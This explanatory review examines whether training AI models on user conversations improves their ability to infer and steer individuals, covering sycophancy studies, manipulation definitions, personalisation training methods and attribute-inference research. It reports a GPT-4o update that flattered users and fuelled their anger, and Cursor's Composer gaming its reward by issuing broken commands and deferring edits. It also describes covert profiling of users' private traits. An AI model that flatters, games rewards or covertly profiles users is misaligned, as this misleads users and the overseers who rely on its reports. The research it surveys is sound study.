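# Does training on user conversations make AI models better at modelling and steering individuals?

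## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of text, some of which now comes from their own users. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". Users can opt out, and other companies set their own rules. Deployment conversations are exchanges between a released model and its users, as opposed to dialogues that paid annotators write or rate. They include exchanges rarely found in books and web pages, in which people explain their troubles, object to an answer, and come to accept it or give up. A model that trains on them might get better at working out who a person is and at changing what that person thinks or does.

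A woman might tell a chatbot, at length, her side of a quarrel with her sister over who should look after their mother. The chatbot suggests that she phone her sister, and she replies that this misses the point. It tries again with more sympathy, and she presses the thumbs-up button. That one conversation can affect later answers by three routes: pooled training, memory and reward.

### Three routes from a conversation to a later answer

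Pooled training means that the company adds the conversation to a training set with many others. A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict huge amounts of text (pre-training), then adjust them on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). The same adjusted weights are used for everybody, so the woman's quarrel may very slightly change the answer that a stranger in another country gets about his brother. The aim is not to keep a record of her, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data.

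Memory changes the model's context and leaves its weights the same. The context is all the text the model receives before it writes: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the system has added. The company stores the conversation, or notes on it, and shows them to the model when the same woman comes back. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and keeps an up-to-date summary of preferences, projects and constraints. If the summary includes the sister, the model can take her into account when the woman asks about a family holiday next month, but the summary doesn't improve its advice to the stranger with the brother.

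Training with reward uses the woman's reaction. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its scores from people, usually indirectly. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would pick. The reward model can then score far more answers than annotators could read. Preference optimisation is more direct. It takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

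When developers train a model on deployment conversations, users take the place of annotators. The woman's thumbs-up is explicit feedback, while her complaint about the phone call is implicit feedback that a developer can turn into a training pair ranking the sympathetic answer above the practical one. Companies use feedback from users to train commercial models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later.

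Training on pooled conversations and training with reward both change a model's weights. Learning to imitate conversations teaches the model what people and assistants tend to write, while reward pushes it towards whatever produces the rewarded reaction, which may or may not be good advice.

In practice the routes mix. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when a user leaves the relevant setting on. Users who have opted out of training may still send a whole conversation to training by rating an answer. The April 2025 update combined the new feedback signal with changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that the combination had made the model sycophantic. Still, the routes need different evidence and remedies. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026)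 also insist on distinguishing between adapting to the current context, retrieving stored information about a user, and changing a model's parameters (weights).

### Why companies want this, and why it worries people

The case for learning from users starts from the fact that they differ. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators' ratings capture the opinions of annotators in an artificial setting. They looked at 5,000 users in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24% answers that a beginner could follow, while half seemed to prefer long answers and 36% short ones, so a model tuned to the majority serves a large minority badly. Memory also lets a model adapt to individual users. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks what to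 buy for an underwater camera flash. With memory, the model names a part that fits the user's own camera and housing instead of producing a generic checklist. Good advice about quarrels surely varies at least as much, because somebody who always gives in needs different advice from somebody who never does.

The fear starts from the same abilities. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps bringing interpersonal conflicts to an assistant. Agreeable replies draw the user back, and the disclosures gradually reveal the user's relationships, insecurities and recurring worries. A system with a concealed objective could then use that knowledge to narrow the user's choices. They present this as a mechanism to test, and acknowledge that existing studies do not establish the whole loop. The philosopher Michael Klenk gives a reason to take it seriously anyway. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*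 (2024), he sees a strong incentive to move from giving reasons to using whatever works better wherever somebody rewards effective influence. A chatbot that knows the woman cannot bear to seem selfish can use that knowledge to advise her kindly or to pressure her.

### Modelling, steering, and two kinds of knowledge

User modelling is inferring or predicting a particular person's traits, views, preferences or next actions. Steering is changing what a person believes, prefers or does, whether or not anyone intended the change. A model can get better at one without getting better at the other.

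A model that plays the user is an example of modelling without steering. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes how to train one on real conversations. Given a user's general purpose and the exchange so far, the model predicts the user's next message, including when the user would stop. Such a model might become very good at predicting that the woman will reject the phone call, but it has nobody to influence because it is trained to imitate users.

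Steering without much modelling is just as easy to find. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to affirm the user's actions and another not to. Afterwards, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the other. The affirming version needed no stored profile or special insight into anyone, because affirmation worked on people in general. Participants also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. This matters for the reward route, because a company that trained on those ratings would be rewarding affirmation.

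General skill with people is also distinct from knowledge of one person. General skill consists of patterns that hold across many people, for instance that someone describing a quarrel often leaves out what they said first. Training on many users' pooled conversations mainly provides this kind of skill. Knowledge of one person consists of facts, such as how much money a particular woman lent her sister in March, and memory supplies these. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, builds this distinction into its definition of personalisation, in which the model adapts when it answers to a user whose information was not in its training data.

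The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because using facts about one person well is itself a general skill, which a model can learn from other people's conversations. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on about the same amount of data from only ten. The model trained on more users did better when an AI judge assessed answers in light of each user's history. Variety among users seems to teach a model something about adapting that a lot of data on a few people does not. Training can also store one user's preferences in the model's weights. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated users in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, and tested it separately from general improvement.

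The question about training is therefore mostly about general skill. Does training on other people's conversations help a model predict or steer someone new, given whatever information it has about that person?

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Steering includes both persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion uses arguments, information or appeals that the person can see and weigh. Manipulation deceives the person, hides its purpose or exploits a weakness. Sources use these terms differently, which matters when comparing their results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and call the benign kind "rational persuasion". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, but treats the boundary between harmful manipulation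 and legitimate influence as a separate difficulty.

Klenk reviews the main attempts to draw that boundary and finds problems with most of them. One defines manipulation as hidden influence, but an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies manipulates even buyers who know what the smell is for, and many hidden mental processes are harmless. Another defines it as influence that bypasses reason, but people often accept testimony on trust without being manipulated, and charm or peer pressure can manipulate someone who is thinking clearly. A third defines it by the intention to trick, which works well for fraud but is hard to apply to software, since an AI system may have no intentions.

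Klenk's own account defines manipulation in terms of indifference. An influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. A system can therefore function manipulatively without anyone intending it to. Suppose that training on thumbs-up ratings teaches a model to tell the woman that her sister is the selfish one, because such answers get more thumbs-up. This would not be manipulation under the intention test, since no engineer wanted it, but it very probably would be under the indifference test. Klenk, writing before 2025, treated chatbots tuned for effective influence as a possible future use. Rewarding user approval is not quite the same thing, but it is close enough to make the example more than hypothetical. The indifference test is broad, though, and a good deal of ordinary advertising would also be manipulative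 under it.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, count a manipulative attempt as a harm even if it fails, and they measure attempts and effects separately. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative behaviours did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or actions. The frequency of these behaviours is therefore poor evidence of how much a model influences people.

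Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when correction or qualification is called for. It describes the model's behaviour, and steering is one of its possible effects. The most popular research definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. This definition suits questions with known answers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is stricter and counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model endorses a false claim after showing, under a neutral prompt, that it can give the right answer.

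A family quarrel has no agreed correct answer to check a model's response against, so Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for cases where the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. They compared models' responses with votes on a Reddit forum where readers judge who is in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the vote had gone against the poster, AI models on average still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This comparison is informative, but it makes the norms of a mostly American crowd the standard. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead asks whether affirming the user came at the expense of independent judgement or a correction that was due. Under this definition, warmth and honest agreement are not sycophantic, and a model can be sycophantic without stating anything false. The definition fits family quarrels better, but someone still has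 to decide when a correction was due, and experts disagree about that. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), unwarranted praise is among the behaviours experts most consistently recognise as sycophantic, but they disagree about many others.

### The comparison that would settle it

Answering the question directly requires training two copies of the same starting model, one on deployment conversations and the other for just as long on something else, such as dialogues by paid annotators. Researchers then test both copies on people whose conversations appear in neither training set, because a copy trained on someone's conversations could score well on that person for that reason alone. They measure how well each copy predicts these people and, separately, how far it changes their views or actions. Running the test with and without a short profile of each person would show whether any gain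 comes from general skill or from better use of personal facts.

Most of the available evidence does not meet this standard, though it is useful for narrower purposes. A product update such as the one in April 2025 shows that something can go wrong at scale, but too many things changed at once to attribute the problem to one of them. Randomised trials of memory isolate the effect of memory well, but they don't measure what training on conversations does to the weights. For example, the relationship-advice trial by Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people over five days and found that they felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whether or not it had information about them. The experiment with the affirming chatbot shows that sycophancy steers people, but it cannot show that conversation data produces sycophancy, because the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic themselves.

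Before-and-after studies come closer to an answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 real conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares models' answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, so a model can learn something from raw conversations. But we can't tell from this kind of comparison whether the same amount of ordinary dialogue would have helped as much.

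Of these studies, the one by Jin and colleagues is probably closest to the direct experiment. They trained copies of one model on the same users' requests but with different rewards. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and chose which suited the individual user better. It preferred the untrained model's answers 38.2% of the time. That rose to 52.7% for a copy trained with a reward that ignored who the user was, and to 61.0% for a copy whose reward took account of a profile of the user. Well over half of the improvement was therefore achieved with a reward that ignored the individual. The judge also scored only how well answers suited people, not whether the model could predict what they would do next or change their minds.

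## How models are trained on user conversations

AI companies keep most deployment conversations private, so much of the published research relies on WildChat. WildChat's makers gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). People who accept these terms may differ from paying customers, but they brought everyday tasks, and many of them reacted to the answers.

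### What users write back

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% open a conversation and 40% make a new request later on. In another 26.51%, users retry the previous request with feedback. For example, a user who has received twenty themes for a summer camp asks for twenty more and adds "make them creative". In nearly 5%, users repeat the request without adding anything useful. Users praise the answer in only 1.25%, since satisfied people tend to leave. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback make up 83% of user messages. These retries average 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests, but in them users often explain quite precisely what was missing.

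Other counts differ. *WildReward* (2026), which uses WildChat to train a reward model, sampled 10,000 exchanges and classed 17% of the follow-ups as negative feedback and 82% as neutral. Some of the neutral follow-ups were questions that might hint at what the first answer lacked. AI classifiers also make many mistakes at this task. When Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, GPT-4o-mini matched their labels (praise, complaint or neither) for only 55% of the messages.

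Some of the feedback would be bad training data even if a classifier found all of it. *WildReward* describes users complaining when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues looked at praise in LMSYS, another public collection, and found that many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk a model into harmful answers, with the user encouraging it.

The logs also show how users like to be answered. Preferences about expertise and length vary a lot, but Jin and colleagues found that most users prefer the same style. Among 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred serious, formal answers and 4.9% casual ones, while 77.1% wanted a clear structure and 9.1% something more free-form. A model that always wrote formally would therefore suit most WildChat users on tone without using any information about them as individuals. This makes it hard to show that a model has learned to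 adapt to individuals, because a model that has only got better at predicting what the average user prefers can score about as well.

### From a complaint to a training pair

Jin and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, starts by cleaning the data. They keep English conversations of at most ten turns, from users with between three and 100 conversations. Fewer than three reveal too little about a person, and more than 100 often means that a program wrote the prompts. They also replace ChatGPT's answers with new ones that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, writes to fit the surrounding messages, so a user's complaint in the training data follows an answer that the user never saw.

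Next, a model reads each user's messages and writes a user profile, which lists up to five points about how that user prefers the assistant to respond. The model isn't instructed to include the user's beliefs, circumstances or weaknesses.

The researchers then make pairs of answers in two ways. For user-guided rewrites, they take a message in which the user retries a request and gives feedback, and have the model revise its earlier answer based on that feedback. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one, as in the example of the sisters' quarrel. A reward model scores both answers using the profile, and the researchers throw out any revision that scores lower than the original.

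User-based rewards cover the many requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to the same request, the reward model scores each one using the user's profile, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

Training on these pairs maximises the following quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log R^{+}-\log R^{-})\big)\big],\qquad R^{+}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x,p)},\qquad R^{-}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x,p)}$$

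The conversation so far is *x*, the profile is *p*, the preferred answer is *y*⁺ and the rejected answer is *y*⁻. π_θ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, which has weights θ, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The ratios *R*⁺ and *R*⁻ measure how much more or less likely training has made the preferred and rejected answers, respectively. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply the result responds to the difference between the two answers, and 𝔼 is the average over all users and examples.

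Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5. Suppose that training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The ratios become 2 and 0.5, and the difference between their logarithms is ln 4. With β set to 1, σ now gives 0.8. The logarithm of σ has risen from about −0.69 to −0.22, and further training pushes it towards zero.

This is direct preference optimisation, a standard method, with the profile *p* added to every term. The profile means the model can learn that the kind of person described by *p* prefers sympathetic answers to practical ones, where it might otherwise learn that people in general do.

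### Does this teach a model about individuals?

To test the result, Jin and colleagues picked 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each and held back each user's last five conversations. OpenAI's o3 wrote a profile of each user from the earlier conversations, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. Each model answered twice, first using only the conversation in progress, and then also using a profile of the user that it had written from the earlier conversations. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each version won.

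| Training | Without a profile | With a profile | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 39.8 | +1.6 |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 52.5 | 54.6 | +2.1 |
| Rewards that ignored the user | 52.7 | 54.2 | +1.5 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 62.5 | +7.9 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 62.3 | +1.3 |

The untrained model gained almost nothing from a profile, so supplying personal information is not enough. After training on user-guided rewrites, the model gained 7.9 points from the same sort of profile. This is the best sign in the study that training on conversations can teach a model to use what it learns about a person.

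The model in the last row also had profiles in its training data, yet a profile at test time added only 1.3 points, because it already scored 61.0 without one. Without a profile, it saw nothing about the user except the current conversation, but it still scored 8.3 points higher than the model trained with rewards that ignored the user. It may have become better at picking up hints from that conversation, or rewards based on thousands of profiles may have taught it what most profiles ask for, which on WildChat would be formal, well-organised answers. Giving each model another user's profile would help to separate these explanations, because a model that uses profiles should do worse with the wrong one.

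It is similarly unclear why training on 1,268 users worked better than training on ten. A larger group asks about more subjects, and that variety could account for some of the gain.

The test design also favours profiles. The judge and the tested model write their profiles from the same history, and both list a few preferences about answers, so a model scores well by satisfying a list that closely resembles its own. Human judges supported the overall result. Ten participants each assessed 50 turns and preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. However, they were judging on behalf of strangers and comparing the trained models with the untrained one, so their preferences confirm that training improved the answers, but not that the profiles were responsible.

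It is also unclear how much the users themselves contributed. On the judge's overall rating, which combines quality with fit to the user, the untrained model scored 32.5. Training on rewrites made without the users' feedback raised the score to 46.3, and training on rewrites that used the feedback raised it to 52.0, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on what users said. Filtering mattered even more. When Jin and colleagues trained this small model on user-guided rewrites without using reward models to remove bad examples, the gain shrank from more than 22 points to 2.5.

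Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from similar data. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch, and fine-tuned two older open models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using WildChat complaints helped. One of the models, Vicuna-7B, rose from 6.09 to 6.86, compared with 6.38 when trained on answers written from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, using the complaints lowered scores. Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 23.4, while answers written from scratch raised it to 28.0.

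They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow instructions less closely. The profile scores may reflect the same effect, since adding a profile lowered instruction-following by one point for user-guided rewrites and by two for user-based rewards. The two studies also differ in method. Liu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the improved answers, whereas Jin and colleagues filtered the data heavily and trained on the contrast between good and bad answers, which they found worked better than imitation. Training on the content of feedback probably helps a model please the person who gave it, but doesn't necessarily make the model better at everything else.

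### Learning in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues use self-distillation, which trains a model to behave from the start more like it does after seeing the user's reaction. The method relies on the fact that a model can often give a better answer after a user complains. It doesn't use profiles, reward models or rewritten answers.

It works on triples: a conversation *x*, the answer *y*, and the user's next message *o*. The researchers show the model the conversation again, but insert the user's next message and label it as a future message that should guide the answer. The probabilities that the model now assigns are its hindsight policy. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and the method compares each token's probability with and without the user's reaction:

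$$A_i=\ln\frac{h_i}{b_i}$$

In this log-ratio, *b*ᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the *i*th token of *y*, given *x* and the tokens of *y* before it, and *h*ᵢ is the probability it assigns to the same token when also given *o*.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or a no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comma after "YES" originally had a probability of 0.60, and that this drops to 0.06 when the model is also given the objection. The log-ratio, ln(0.06/0.60), is about −2.3, so training makes a comma much less likely at that point, and the model will more often stop after "YES". The word "YES" itself might go from 0.50 to 0.55, a log-ratio of about +0.1, which reinforces it slightly. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, but the log-ratio singles out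 the part that led to the objection. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities would barely have moved, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the exchange. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw this pattern in two dozen examples.

They also prove a result that assumes users choose their next message according to how much they value the answer, and that the model takes account of that message as an ideal statistician would. Under these assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over possible reactions, equals the user's hidden reward for that answer minus a normalising term. Real users and models only roughly fit the assumptions. But if the result holds even approximately, the method pushes a model towards whatever users value, and if they value flattery, it has the same dangers as training on approval.

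The 14,000 conversations yielded about 50,000 triples. Qwen3-8B improved by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained about a point on AlpacaEval. These conversations came from a curated 3% of WildChat that was rich in feedback. Training on a random sample of the same size improved Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by only 1.4 points.

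As a control, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistant's answers in the same conversations, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. At least in this data, the old answers are poor examples for a modern model to copy, and the useful information is in how users reacted to them.

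The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and updated Qwen3-4B after the user's comments. A judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The adapted model did as well as or better than the original model with a full description of the user's preferences in its prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence and retained the earlier ones.

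The models learned quickly, but the setup made learning easier. The simulated users were told to comment only on their preferences, whereas most real follow-ups are requests for something new. The judge was told to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and to ignore factual correctness. The experiments show that training on a few dozen reactions can adjust a model's weights to fit one person's taste in prose, but they don't test whether the model can tell what that person believes or will do next.

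### Keeping up with one person

Self-distillation leaves no readable record of what a model has learned about a user. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) add such a record in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*. Their system, HypReflect, reads a user's history in chunks and writes hypotheses about the user's preferences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. It regularly compares the most recent sets of hypotheses, merges those that agree and revises those that later evidence contradicts. During training, the model is given these hypotheses both with and without the user's next message, so the training signal still comes from that message.

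One of Hwang and colleagues' tests comes closer to user modelling than anything above. In a flight recommendation task, the model sees which flights a user has chosen and must predict the next choice. Without training, Qwen3.5-9B got 41.7% right when it only read the history and 46.8% when it first wrote hypotheses about the user. Full training with HypReflect raised this to 76.0%. The untrained model reached 53.6% when given the trained model's hypotheses, so training had improved the description of the user, but had improved the use of that description far more. Plain self-distillation on the raw history reached 74.4%, only 1.6 points below the full method, which suggests that the hypotheses themselves added little.

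The skill also carried over to new people. In a separate test with multi-session conversations, Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 300 users. The judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one 67.7% of the time for those users and 68.1% for users not in the training data. This is good evidence that training on some people can improve a model's answers to others, but the data came from benchmarks, so it isn't evidence about deployment conversations. In the flight task, hidden preferences over four features define each user, which makes these users much simpler than real travellers. Even with such users, accuracy dropped from 76.0% to 63.8% when the same model predicted hotel choices.

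Other systems from 2026 differ mainly in where they store what they learn. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps written hypotheses about a user's short-term intent and long-term preferences, without any training. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an agent an explicit memory that it revises when the user's tastes change, for instance when they have a new favourite drink. *WASP* (2026) compresses a user's history into a small, fixed-size set of tokens on the user's own device, so the history need not leave it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) instead trains a personal agent while its owner uses it, from repeated requests, corrections and explicit comments. Users can read and delete a written hypothesis far more easily than a change to a model's weights.

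All of these systems need reactions to learn from, but real users give few. *COPE* (2026) assumes that users comment only occasionally. It represents each user by an embedding (a list of numbers that training adjusts) and has the model evaluate its own answers to help make up for the missing feedback.

### Live products

Companies have published some accounts of training live products in this way, and Meta's is the fullest. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. After releasing a version, the team filtered users' conversations with it for privacy and safety, chose a varied sample, and paid annotators to say which of two replies was more engaging. The team then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the next version. Most of the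 judgements therefore came from annotators, who worked mostly from real users' conversations.

The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used these two predictions only to help select training examples, because a model trained directly on them could game them too easily.

Each new version faced a seven-day trial on randomly assigned users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, raising how regularly people used the characters by up to 8.8% and how much they used them by up to 19.4%. Some of these gains came from new features, such as image generation. Increasing engagement is steering in the plain sense of changing what people do, here among real users of a mass-market product. It isn't persuasion, since getting people to chat for longer is very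 different from changing their minds.

In one of the trials, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. People used the characters 10.6% more when they ran on the copy trained on the newer prompts. A company with a steady supply of new conversations therefore has an advantage that an old public collection such as WildChat can't provide.

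The supply of user conversations doesn't guarantee progress. For version 12, the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones in 70.7% of cases on user conversations, which was unusually high. But real users who chatted with the characters did so 2.9% less. The new replies had scored higher because of errors in the reward model, not because the characters had become more engaging. The team afterwards treated any figure above 65% as a warning.

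*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that human reviewers read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model without annotators. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company turns users' responses directly into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours. In a trial with users, the training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. Composer also learned unwanted ways to avoid penalties. It began to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the company had been discarding those cases. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since code it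 hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Asking questions is often good behaviour, which made this harder to spot, and the company noticed only because the rate of edits was falling.

Jackson and colleagues prefer real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead trains a model to simulate users by predicting their next message in human conversations. It adds people's explanations of why they wrote what they did, and uses the model as a practice partner for other AI systems. If such simulators become accurate, developers could have their systems practise on simulated users at a scale that no live trial allows.

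Most of these products learn from many users in aggregate, but some also use individual histories. *InitGen* (2026) describes a feature of a live assistant that suggests what to ask as soon as a user opens the app. The feature draws on the user's history and profile. Its developers retrain it daily on new interactions and measure success by how often people click its suggestions. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their own programmers work.

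## How well models infer and predict individual users

A model can adapt to individuals only if it can learn about them from what they write. It has to infer facts about a person, such as age, income or temperament, and predict what that person will say, choose or prefer. A chatbot might correctly infer that a user who describes a quarrel with her sister is in her fifties, but fail to predict whether she will phone her sister.

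Scores for either ability mean little without a baseline. A program that always guesses whatever is most common can be right about most people without knowing anything about any of them, as the WildChat users' preference for formal answers showed.

### Guessing private facts

In the best-known early test, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine language models to guess eight attributes of the users, including location, age, sex and income. In one of their examples, GPT-4 places a user who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn" in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, compared with 51% for Llama-2 7B, the smallest of Meta's Llama-2 models. GPT-4 did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

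This task was easier than guessing facts about a random stranger. The researchers didn't know the users' real attributes, so they read the comments, sometimes searched the web, and labelled whatever they could work out. They tested the models only on labels they were at least "quite certain" of, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160, or about a quarter. The study shows that GPT-4 came close to a careful human reader on facts that such a reader could find, at about a hundredth of the cost, but it provides less evidence about the other three quarters.

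Removing explicit clues only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring location. Its accuracy fell from about 86% to 55% after a commercial tool stripped out the places, dates, ages and organisations it detected.

Chat histories differ from Reddit posts because people write them for a machine, often about work. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. They knew the users' age, gender and country from surveys and platform records. They removed messages in which users described themselves outright and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The table shows weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model finds more of a group's members and puts fewer other people in the group.

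| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier (XGBoost) | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama identified the correct country for about 81% of users, while always answering "India" would have been right for 43%. It identified gender correctly for about 76%, compared with 66% for always answering "male", and age for about 52%, compared with about 40% for a constant guess. The model clearly inferred something from the chats, but for gender and age it improved on a constant guess by only ten or twelve percentage points.

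Llama's errors were systematic. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it got the age bracket wrong for all 59 users aged 45 or over. In its written explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign that a user was male, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. Brazilians were easier to place because they wrote in Portuguese.

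Zaman and Garimella also report that the model typically settled on the right country and gender within the first 5% of a user's history. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measured when a correct guess stopped changing, and a model that assumes everyone is a man will be correct about every man from the first message. On average, the model needed 21% of the history for men and 37% for women, which supports this reading. The paper is also unclear about whether the researchers removed place names before the test, so some of the success on country may come from users mentioning where they live.

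For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. The same model predicted age, education and voting preference best from ChatGPT logs, gender and income best from Google searches, and religion best from YouTube searches. A chat history is therefore about as revealing as the records that advertisers have used for years. A company also wouldn't have to infer everything, because users volunteered personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million original messages.

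A model can also write an open-ended list of guesses about a user instead of filling in a form. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prompts a model to list as many stable attributes of the user as possible, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and allows "very speculative but plausible" ones. Users can judge some guesses of this kind themselves. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students rated models' guesses about their political views, and 71% found GPT-4.1 Mini at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

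### Guessing personality

Personality is harder to infer, partly because people rarely state it. Most studies compare a model's scores for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with scores from a questionnaire. They report the correlation *r*, which is 0 when the model's scores have no linear relationship with the questionnaire's and 1 when that relationship is perfect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged a correlation of .29 on Facebook status updates in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023).

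*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested live conversation. Each of 566 Americans exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot, which then scored their personality from the transcript. The average correlation was .443 when the researchers had told the bot to draw out the user's personality without revealing this, .218 when they had told it only to get to know the user, and .117 when they had given it the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. Squaring these correlations shows that the guesses accounted for about 20% of the variation between people with the probing bot and just over 1% with the assistant.

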